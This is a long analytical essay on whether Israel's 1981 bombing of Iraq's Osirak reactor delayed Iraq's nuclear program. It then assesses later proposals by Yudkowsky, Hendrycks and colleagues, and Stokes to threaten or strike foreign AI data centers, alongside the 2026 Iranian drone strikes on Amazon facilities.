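The strongest argument for the raid concerns Kuwait. Reiter quotes Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, who wrote in 2004 that the raid caused "just enough of a delay to prevent [Saddam] from ever acquiring" a bomb, meaning that he had none when he faced the United States in 1991 and never got another chance. Nicholas Kristof of the New York Times went further in 2002, writing that without the raid Iraq would have had nuclear weapons in the 1980s and might by then have had "a province called Kuwait."

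The fear was reasonable. Saddam had told his officers in 1978 that a bomb would let Arab armies fight for land without facing nuclear threats, and an Iraq that could threaten a nuclear reply would have been much more dangerous to expel from Kuwait. Pollack's argument assumes that Saddam would still have invaded in 1990 even with a working bomb project, and the record favors that assumption. In 1988 Iraq was planning for a first weapon in 1991, but Saddam invaded in August 1990 without waiting for it, so he does not seem to have timed the invasion around his scientists' progress.

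The argument still requires that Iraq would have had a bomb, or a good prospect of one, by the summer of 1990. Of the versions in the table, only the one with undetected cheating leads to that outcome.

### The war and the inspectors

Critics of the raid reply that the 1991 war and subsequent inspections ended Iraq's program, a decade after the strike. Ramberg, writing for the Arms Control Association, adds that the wartime bombing missed large parts of the program because the coalition knew too little about it, and inspectors had to destroy the rest. He concludes that against a determined government "it takes personnel on the ground." He also stresses that if Saddam had not made the mistake of invading Kuwait, Israel would have faced a hidden program much harder to bomb than Osirak.

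Pollack's argument already includes the defenders' reply that a delay only has to last until something else ends the program, as happened in Iraq. Ramberg himself accepts this principle when he writes about sabotage. He says that the longer an interruption lasts, the better the chance that other events will reduce a government's wish or ability to build a bomb.

The rejoinder is sound if the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, but that is disputed. If Reiter is right that cheating at Osirak would have failed, Iraq would have had no bomb in August 1990 with or without the raid. The same coalition would have defeated it, and the same inspectors would have arrived with one more reactor to inspect. If the defenders are right that Iraq would have cheated successfully, the raid made that defeat and those inspections possible. The invasion of Kuwait shows why it matters whether cheating would have worked,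 but it is not evidence for either side.

The evidence on French staff, fuel and inspections makes it unlikely that Iraq could have cheated successfully. The better guess is therefore that Iraq was somewhat nearer to a bomb in January 1991 than it would have been had Israel left the reactor alone. This is only a guess, and there is a smaller chance that the raid prevented something much worse. Betts has good reason to doubt that the raid delayed the program, but his suggestion that it may have sped the program up depends on the same kind of guess about what would have happened without the raid.

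### Comparing Osirak with other attacks

In 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to study more than a single case. They first listed every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every time a government had seriously considered one.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps first asked why states attack nuclear programs. They found that neither the risk of retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation explained much. Governments attacked when they thought a rival might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it had one. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann names two main sources of that fear: a history of violent conflict between the two states and an authoritarian government in the one with the nuclear program.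 He suggests that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime strikes caused delays, though the effect was "rather modest." Raids during a war between the attacker and the target did worse, because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. Strikes worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when international law gives them the least support.

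Some wartime attacks on nuclear programs failed. According to Fuhrmann, British commandos failed in 1942 to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. In 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying away the remaining heavy water. Iraq bombed the nuclear power plant that Iran was building at Bushehr several times in the 1980s.

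Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, explain that Osirak was an easier target because Iraq had concentrated its program in one place, so Israel needed to destroy only one facility. They argue that the raid also had an indirect benefit because it "stigmatized" the program and made foreign suppliers less willing to help, and they cite France's refusal to aid Baghdad afterward. This oversimplifies how suppliers responded. France kept negotiating over a new reactor for three or four years, and Reiter finds no solid evidence that the raid, rather than Mitterrand's own policy, made France insist on Caramel fuel. Other suppliers kept selling to Iraq.

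This research is useful for judging claims that strikes always work or always backfire, but much less useful for deciding what happened in Iraq. The two authors count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Osirak is half of the evidence for the modest peacetime delay, so that finding is not independent evidence of a delay at Osirak. With so few cases, classifying one differently can also change the result. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer groups the cases differently, counting three precise attacks on nuclear infrastructure, including the wartime raids on the Norwegian plant.

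The sixteen attacks also provide fewer than sixteen separate tests, because the strikes Fuhrmann lists against states without nuclear weapons hit the programs of only four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. To judge whether a strike delayed a program, a researcher has to estimate what the program would have achieved without it, which is also what makes Osirak hard to assess. For example, Fuhrmann writes that American cruise missiles "significantly curtailed" Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program when they hit a plant at Zaafaraniyah in January 1993. But the Gulf War had ended that program two years earlier, and inspectors had been dismantling what was left since 1991, so although the missiles destroyed buildings, there was little of the program left to delay.

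Governments also choose their targets. Israel struck Iraq and Syria, each of which had one building that mattered most. American officials considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and Indian leaders considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s. None of them did, and all three countries later tested nuclear weapons. A defender of preventive strikes could read this as evidence that restraint fails. It may equally mean that governments hold back when an attack looks too risky or unlikely to work, in which case the attacks that did happen make such strikes look more effective than they are.

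### Osirak after the strikes on Iran

After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, several writers went back to Osirak for guidance, mostly rearguing the existing evidence. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, relies on Braut-Hegghammer's interviews and states her conclusion more strongly, writing that the raid turned "an incoherent and exploratory nuclear endeavor" into a drive for a bomb. He thinks it very possible that Iraq would have had a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, slightly later than her estimate.

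Dany Shoham, a former Israeli military intelligence analyst, takes the opposite view. In the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), he states in a chart comparing the three Israeli campaigns that the raid "set back Iraqi bomb by decades." He gives no evidence for this and does not mention the program that inspectors uncovered in 1991. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that the raid had eliminated Saddam's nuclear ambitions, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025). Captured Iraqi records and the history of the covert program show that those ambitions outlasted the reactor.

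In 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned?*, Albert Wolf writes that the raid delayed Iraq's program but led Saddam to "double down" on enrichment, which is close to Braut-Hegghammer's account of mixed effects. Wolf also groups Osirak with attacks on "advanced or dispersed" programs, which were less successful than the Syrian strike. That grouping is hard to accept, since Iraq's program in 1981 was neither advanced nor dispersed, and it became dispersed afterward in response to the raid.

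### How much a few years are worth

Much of this disagreement is about facts, some of which can no longer be recovered. The open questions include whether French technicians would have reported misuse, whether France would have cut off the fuel, and when Saddam would have ordered secret enrichment if Israel had never attacked. Better access to French and Iraqi archives could help answer them. Iraqi records might show, for example, whether anyone had proposed secret enrichment before June 1981.

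Archival evidence cannot settle how much a short delay is worth. If everyone accepted Feldman's estimate of three to four years, Begin, who spoke of an Iraqi bomb as another Holocaust, would have thought that delay enough to justify the raid, and perhaps even a one-in-ten chance of it. Someone more worried about the later danger could still object that the raid had replaced a reactor under inspection with a program that nobody was inspecting. The two would also weigh the eleven deaths and the damage to the rule against preventive attack differently.

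The value of a delay also depends on how governments use it. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that an attacker must follow a strike by addressing the target's own security fears, or the strike may prove counterproductive. Ford, who is more favorable to the raid, similarly recommends that diplomats offer incentives to end the nuclear program while planners prepare further strikes. The United States grew closer to Saddam because it wanted an Arab ally against Iran, and outside governments did little to pressure or reassure Iraq until he invaded Kuwait.

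## Proposals to threaten or strike AI projects

Since 2023 several American writers have argued that governments should be ready to attack an AI project in another country, or have predicted that governments will attack one. They disagree about what should trigger an attack. One names a country building a large computing cluster outside a treaty, others name a state automating its AI research, and an analyst at a Washington think tank names China coming close to human-level AI. None of them supports striking a rival on its declared intent alone, although two cite AI companies' statements about their plans as evidence.

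### Airstrikes to enforce a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the earliest of these proposals and also cited Osirak. He believes that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. In a 2023 essay for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an end to all large training runs, the long computations that produce advanced AI models. States would cap the computing power anyone could use, with no exception for governments or militaries, and would track all sales of GPUs, the chips that do most of this computing. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted them to fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and to accept some risk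 of a nuclear exchange.

Under his proposal, a country would be liable to attack for what it does, regardless of its reasons. A government that promised to use its cluster for medical research would be as liable as one that said it wanted to rule the world, because he thinks the AI itself is dangerous, whoever builds it. He told governments not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests, whereas the Begin doctrine applies only to enemies.

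Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He answered that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if a nuclear-armed target threatened to retaliate. He still thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first made sense. He also wanted states to announce well in advance what would make them use force, because he thought uncertainty about this had started both world wars.

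Other critics pointed out that most treaties bind only their members. Yudkowsky agreed, and called it "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it would strike a country that had not signed. But he cited the attack on Osirak as a precedent, adding that without it Iraq "might well have possessed nuclear weapons" when it invaded Kuwait. That is more than the evidence supports, since Iraq would have needed to make plutonium at the reactor for years without French technicians or inspectors stopping it. The treaty positions were also the reverse of those in his plan, since Iraq had joined the NPT and Israel, which carried out the attack, had not.

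One reader replied that Israel had made the right decision, but that the raid was no precedent for this plan because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorized it. The reader added that governments had never signed an agreement to bomb suspected reactors, even when many experts expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. The reader is right about the law, since the Security Council condemned the raid, but Yudkowsky had claimed only that a state had done this kind of thing before.

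A related essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, puts more weight on legality. It proposes that states gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers and use them only under international supervision. The rule would be backed by force, but that force would be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided," because any government could avoid it by complying. This answers people who hear the proposal as a call for indiscriminate violence. It is a weaker answer to the objection that nobody has the right to enforce the rule in a country that never accepted it. The Security Council could impose such a rule on every state, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto it.

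### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to overpower all the others, so its rivals would act before that happened. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals respond with preventive sabotage to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance." The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

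The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. The paper's abstract makes that comparison but does not mention Osirak. It also presents MAIM as describing the position AI powers are already in, so the idea is partly a forecast and partly advice.

An "aggressive bid" for dominance is hard to use as a trigger because "aggressive" and "dominance" describe the purpose of an action. Two countries could run identical training programs while only one of them sought dominance. A third country would have to judge their intent, as Begin did, unless it could point to an activity that counted as a bid whatever the motive.

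In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's center, defend AI deterrence against its critics. They draw the line for disrupting a rival's project at "intelligence recursion," meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people. They chose this line because they think recursion is the most plausible way for a country to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It is also a plausible way for humans to lose control of AI, which would threaten the country's allies as well as its enemies. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of a rival's AIs were engineering the next generation by themselves.

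Under this proposal, states would signal which situations would bring severe sabotage, start with milder interventions rather than bombing to show their discomfort, and escalate if the rival carried on. Meanwhile, they would discuss red lines and work toward inspecting one another's data centers. A rival that protected its project heavily, refused to be open about it and ignored the early warnings would have given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

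So intent is again part of the argument, though Hendrycks and Khoja would infer it from conduct. Conduct is better evidence than a quotation, but it is still ambiguous. A government that fears theft or sabotage has good reason to protect its data centers and say little about them, even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja use declarations at an earlier step, to argue that most leading AI companies are planning for recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage," and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. They argue that states cannot stake their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. But they also write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

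On this view, ambitious statements count as evidence but reassuring ones do not. This is partly reasonable, because a state planning to dominate its rivals would offer the same reassurance as one that was not. But a company that needs investors also has an incentive to make ambitious statements. Amodei and Altman run private firms and cannot commit the American government to a bid for dominance. A foreign intelligence service would learn something from their essays about where the technology may be going, but much less about what Washington would do with it.

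Hendrycks and Khoja draw a comparison with what they call the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear efforts, and never mention Osirak. By the usual definitions this is prevention, the word Hendrycks and his coauthors had used in March, and the difference matters for the same reason as in 1981. RAND researchers had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. They accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect norms to change as security officials understand the stakes. That may happen, but until it does, a state that carried out such an attack would be relying on a rule that other governments had not accepted.

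### Wildeford and other critics of MAIM

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if AI systems took over AI research, a lead of months could grow too large to close. The two sides disagree about how fast research would go once people were no longer doing it, which cannot be inferred from the present gap.

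Wildeford and Delaney also argue that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear power can count on being able to retaliate and will usually know whom to retaliate against, while a state whose AI project fails may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither feature, because rivals would act before superintelligence existed rather than in reply to an attack, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a state from pursuing a project even if it doesn't know who the saboteur would be.

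That is a fair answer about deterrence, but it fits badly with their ladder of escalation. They want the early interventions to show a particular state's discomfort and its willingness to go further. Anonymous sabotage can't do that, because the victim might blame the wrong country, or take it for an ordinary technical failure and carry on.

David Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney also object that governments may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. But agencies prepare many options that no leader ever uses. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organization, have proposed a framework for assessing when leaders would choose a preventive attack.

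Abecassis also worries that if recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would see the line crossed too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that if the process were faster, states could agree on earlier red lines that leave a wider margin. An earlier line would be safer for the state that feels threatened, but it would fall closer to the AI-assisted research that companies already do, which Hendrycks and Khoja had been careful to exclude.

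Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who called the threat coercive, question whether it would change a rival's mind. A state that gives up its AI program under threat loses about as much as it would if it carried on and its rivals wrecked the program, so it gains little by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful if it steers the rival away from the riskiest methods. This works if the forbidden activity is narrow, because a country that avoids recursion can keep the rest of its AI industry. It would not work for a threat against advanced AI in general.

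Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the race, not MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work. They are right that the race can frighten states that have never heard of MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to act and has plans ready may find it harder to wait for better information.

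IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and two conclusions, starting from what China will expect to happen to itself. American companies are ahead by some months, so by MAIM's own logic the first projects at risk would be American, though discussion in Washington often treats the United States as the state that might attack.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, disputes the premise that a country without the most advanced AI would be helpless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use its full capabilities. An AI would also have no reliable way into systems kept off any network. It might therefore fight a cyberwar better than anyone does now and still leave its enemy able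 to fight back. The argument is stronger for roughly human-level AI than for superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can infer from what Russian hackers achieved. But it does require MAIM's defenders to show that dominance is likely enough to justify the risk of war.

### The Stokes report

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks how that would affect competition between the United States and China.

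News coverage focused on bombing. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the report as "suggesting military strikes." The executive summary is much milder. One of its nine recommendations is that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China about AI and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions strikes or Osirak.

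Stokes does discuss strikes further on. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Wilkins's use of "consider" in the headline is therefore fair, but the OECD entry presents strikes as a proposal when Stokes wants officials to study them as an option.

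His trigger is a capability. He thinks that if China made a surprise breakthrough and had AGI, or was close to it, the government should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes before the system was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this sort of threshold. They call "AGI" vacuous as a red line because a rival could not tell from it what to avoid.

Stokes gives further reasons for caution in the executive summary. He writes that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable," in which case nobody could say when China had crossed the line. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power and might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. He recommends a technically sophisticated way of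 tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. Without one, an American president would have to act on a guess about China's progress and probably its intentions.

Wilkins also reads a passage about how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader as describing the United States. But either country could be ahead in Stokes's scenarios, so the passage could equally describe a Chinese attack on an American project.

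The four versions compare as follows.

| Proposal | What would set off an attack | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A country outside the treaty builds a GPU cluster | Osirak, as a precedent |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | An aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance | Nuclear mutual assured destruction |
| Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025 | Fully autonomous AI research | American action against Iran's nuclear program |
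| Stokes, 2026 | China has AGI or is close to it | How officials once learned about nuclear weapons |

### How the report sounded in China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might or might not use them later. He warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during a conflict with the United States, not in peacetime to stop a rival's research.

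Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, answered Stokes on 5 September. According to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), he wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by striking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said he was not hoping for war, and that only the certainty of very severe consequences would deter an attack.

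Hu argued against dismissing Stokes's ideas as a private fantasy, because Stokes had worked on national security for the American government and now studied the region for a prominent think tank. He took them as a sign that part of Washington's strategic community might see military force as a last means of keeping America's lead in technology. An American could likewise read Hu's column as a hint of what Beijing would do. Both would be drawing conclusions about a government from someone who holds no post in it and does not speak for it.

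### Resilience and restraint

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share Hendrycks's concern about an all-out race in which each state expects that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, but they recommend a different response. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the United States could deter conflict over AI without disrupting its own progress.

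Their model is the Cold War. Once both superpowers had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a surprise attack, neither had much to gain from striking first. Similarly, if an attack could set back American AI only briefly, a rival would have less reason to risk war by attacking.

This conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and they warn that a hidden and heavily defended race would invite panic. Resilience removes the reward for attacking, but it also removes a rival's last means of stopping a bid for dominance. If that rival believes dominance is possible, it may attack before the defenses are finished. If it thinks, as Stokes does, that AGI would bring power slowly and uncertainly, it can accept them. The choice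 between the two strategies therefore depends heavily on how governments come to view AGI, and Washington and Beijing may view it differently.

Rehman and colleagues favor restraint and assurance over threats, where assurance means giving a rival reason to believe it will be safe if it also holds back. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt with no way to detect and stop cheating, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to allow verification. Both sides want credible restraint but disagree about whether threats would help achieve it. Governments can hold talks without settling that disagreement. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

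## Whether the lessons of Osirak carry over to AI projects

Of the main proposals to attack or sabotage AI projects, only Yudkowsky's cites Osirak as a precedent. Osirak was unusually well suited to an air raid because it was a single reactor that had not started up, in a country whose army was busy fighting Iran. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, and they differ from Osirak in most of the ways that mattered in 1981.

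| Feature | Osirak in June 1981 | Leading AI projects in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One reactor | Dozens of large data centers, most of them American |
| Foreign supplier | France, which had to send fresh fuel about every two months | Chip factories in Taiwan, whose chips run for years after delivery |
| Moment after which attack is harder | Start-up, because of radiation | None agreed, though copying a finished model comes close |
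| Inspection | IAEA safeguards, with gaps | No international inspectors |
| Telling peaceful from military use | Difficult, but large-scale misuse needed visible changes | Harder, because the same chips can do both |
| What survives an attack | Scientists and some enriched uranium | Researchers, methods, copied models and chips elsewhere |
| Power to retaliate | Limited | Nuclear weapons in both countries |

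### Many sites, few suppliers

Israel needed only 16 bombs because Osirak was one building. Companies have spread AI computing much more widely. The research group Epoch AI compiles a database, *AI data centers*, from satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites that together held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so an attacker who destroyed all of them would leave more than half of that power intact.

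Epoch estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, as 蕃新聞 reported in October. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that three of the 60 largest sites are in China. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch has studied closely, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An American planner would therefore have fewer targets than a Chinese one, but none is known to matter to China's program as Osirak did to Iraq's.

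The supply of chips is much more concentrated. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan's position resembles France's in 1981, except that France could have stopped Osirak within months by withholding fuel. Once delivered, a chip needs only electricity, so an embargo slows the growth of a country's computing power but leaves it with the computers it has. American companies also rely on the same Taiwanese factories, and they buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China.

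Osirak is a closer match for a small state with one large cluster of imported chips and no nuclear weapons, the kind of country Yudkowsky may have had in mind. But such a state would depend heavily on its chip supplier, which could refuse further deliveries long before anyone needed to consider bombing.

### When an attack would be too late

Begin argued that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up and became radioactive. AI projects have no comparable start-up date. Oscar Delaney of IAPS points out that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence, and that the United States could enlarge its data centers and training runs so gradually that China never saw a clear moment to act.

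The nearest equivalent to Osirak's start-up is when developers finish training a model and copy its weights, the numbers that make it up. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Bombing the data center after that would destroy machines that run the model, but not the model itself. Begin feared that bombing a running reactor would endanger more bystanders. A late attack on a data center would not add that danger, but it would achieve much less than an earlier one. An outside government would also be unlikely to know when the weights would be copied, whereas Israel and the United States roughly agreed on when Osirak would be ready.

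Nobody inspects AI projects as the IAEA inspected Tuwaitha, but outsiders can still learn a lot about them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the group's database of chip imports, which is built from customs and production records. Together with the group's map of sites, the database helps show how much computing power a country has and where it is, but not what the chips are computing. Making bomb material quickly at Osirak would have required changes that people at the site could see, but a company could switch a data center from answering customers' questions to automating AI research without moving anything.

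Military use is also hard to isolate. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, describes how commercial and military work can share a building and how the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats computing power as a resource for fighting wars. A rival could truthfully say that an American data center had military value, but the same would be true of many others.

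### What an attack would leave behind

Iraq still had its physicists and its enriched uranium after the raid. An AI developer would probably keep more after an attack: its researchers, their methods, copies of its models and the chips at its other sites. It could also buy new chips quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose a country's total capacity grows at that rate and an attack destroys half of it. New deliveries would restore the old level in a little over five months, or a little over eight months if the attack destroyed nine-tenths.

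Those figures are too optimistic for the victim, because an attack would also destroy buildings and power connections, which take longer to replace than chips. Even after returning to its old level, the country would be behind where it would have been without the attack. An attacker could make the delay much longer by stopping chip production in Taiwan, but that would mean attacking or blockading a third party whose factories supply much of the world, very likely including the attacker.

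The biggest difference between the cases is the risk of retaliation. In 1981 Israel had reason to fear diplomatic isolation and perhaps a raid on Dimona, but Iraq had no weapon that could threaten Israel's survival. An attack on American or Chinese soil would risk nuclear war. Delaney gives fear of escalation as one reason China might not attack even if it expected American superintelligence to end its status as a great power. The attacker would also need stronger evidence than Israel did, because a mistaken strike would harm it far more than the Osirak strike harmed Israel.

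### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guard sent drones against Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. According to Amazon's statement in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones directly hit two of the company's facilities in the Emirates, and one drone struck near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

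Amazon first expected to restore connections at one affected site within several hours, then wrote that recovery would take "at least a day," according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. It soon warned of a prolonged recovery. The drones had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting had caused more damage. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* counts 25 interrupted services and 34 impaired ones. Two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates, each a separate group of facilities, were badly affected.

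Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still working on two others. In March heise had reported fewer disruptions in Bahrain than in the Emirates, but by September Bahrain was worse off. Either the first reports understated the damage there or later attacks added to it.

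Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Those who had kept data only in Bahrain lost it. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment and has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

The attack is good evidence that drones can close a commercial data center for more than six months, and that neither attacker nor owner can predict the outage well. It also suggests that the center's work can move to other sites. An AI developer with copies of its models elsewhere would be in much the same position as Amazon's customers with backups. Moving a large training run would be harder, because it needs thousands of connected chips and spare ones are scarce.

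The strikes are much weaker evidence about preventive attack. Iran was retaliating during a war by hitting commercial sites in countries without nuclear weapons, not trying to stop a rival's AI research. Reports differ on its stated reasons. Haranas reports that the Revolutionary Guard attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, while the American Security Project cites Iranian state media as saying Iran wanted to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. If the second account is right, Iran struck the sites without knowing whether they had the military use that was supposed to justify the attack.

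Iran then published a list of further targets and argued that such facilities were "functional extensions of adversarial power," according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). The article describes the Gulf sites as mainly serving civilian needs such as banking and health care. Iran's argument would cover almost any large cloud company that sells to a government.

### A declared ambition, put through Begin's reasons

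Iran claimed to be acting on Amazon's work for the American military. A government acting on declared intent would instead have to interpret its rival's statements about AI, and even genuine official statements can mislead.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI." Suppose an analyst in a rival capital counts uses of "Super Intelligence" in American official documents and finds few until late September, then a jump. The analyst concludes that Washington has begun a bid for superintelligence, and a minister asks whether the evidence would meet Begin's five reasons for striking Osirak.

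Begin claimed that Iraq had named its target. The published extracts of Trump's order mention American innovators and opportunities, but no foreign enemy. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that he did call anyone who still uses the old term "the enemy." An analyst who searched for the order's language and that remark together would find both, and could badly misunderstand them.

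Begin also argued that Osirak could make bombs, whereas the order creates no new capability. It defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions." A program that recommends films would qualify. The law firm Wiley concludes in its 2 October alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, that the order changes federal terminology but not the technologies that federal law covers. Giella gives the example of awards that the Energy Department announced to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science," which included projects on chemical separations and on reasoning about the subsurface.

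The change of name proves nothing either way about inspections and diplomacy. The order's deadline is only for paperwork. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) explains that the president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition. The analyst's count would mostly measure how fast agencies edited their websites. The White House's own site still carried a promise to "Lead the World in AI" three days after the order.

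Translation could make the mistake easier. American technology companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's term is two capitalized words. Chinese has neither capital letters nor spaces between words, so a Chinese reader could easily miss the distinction.

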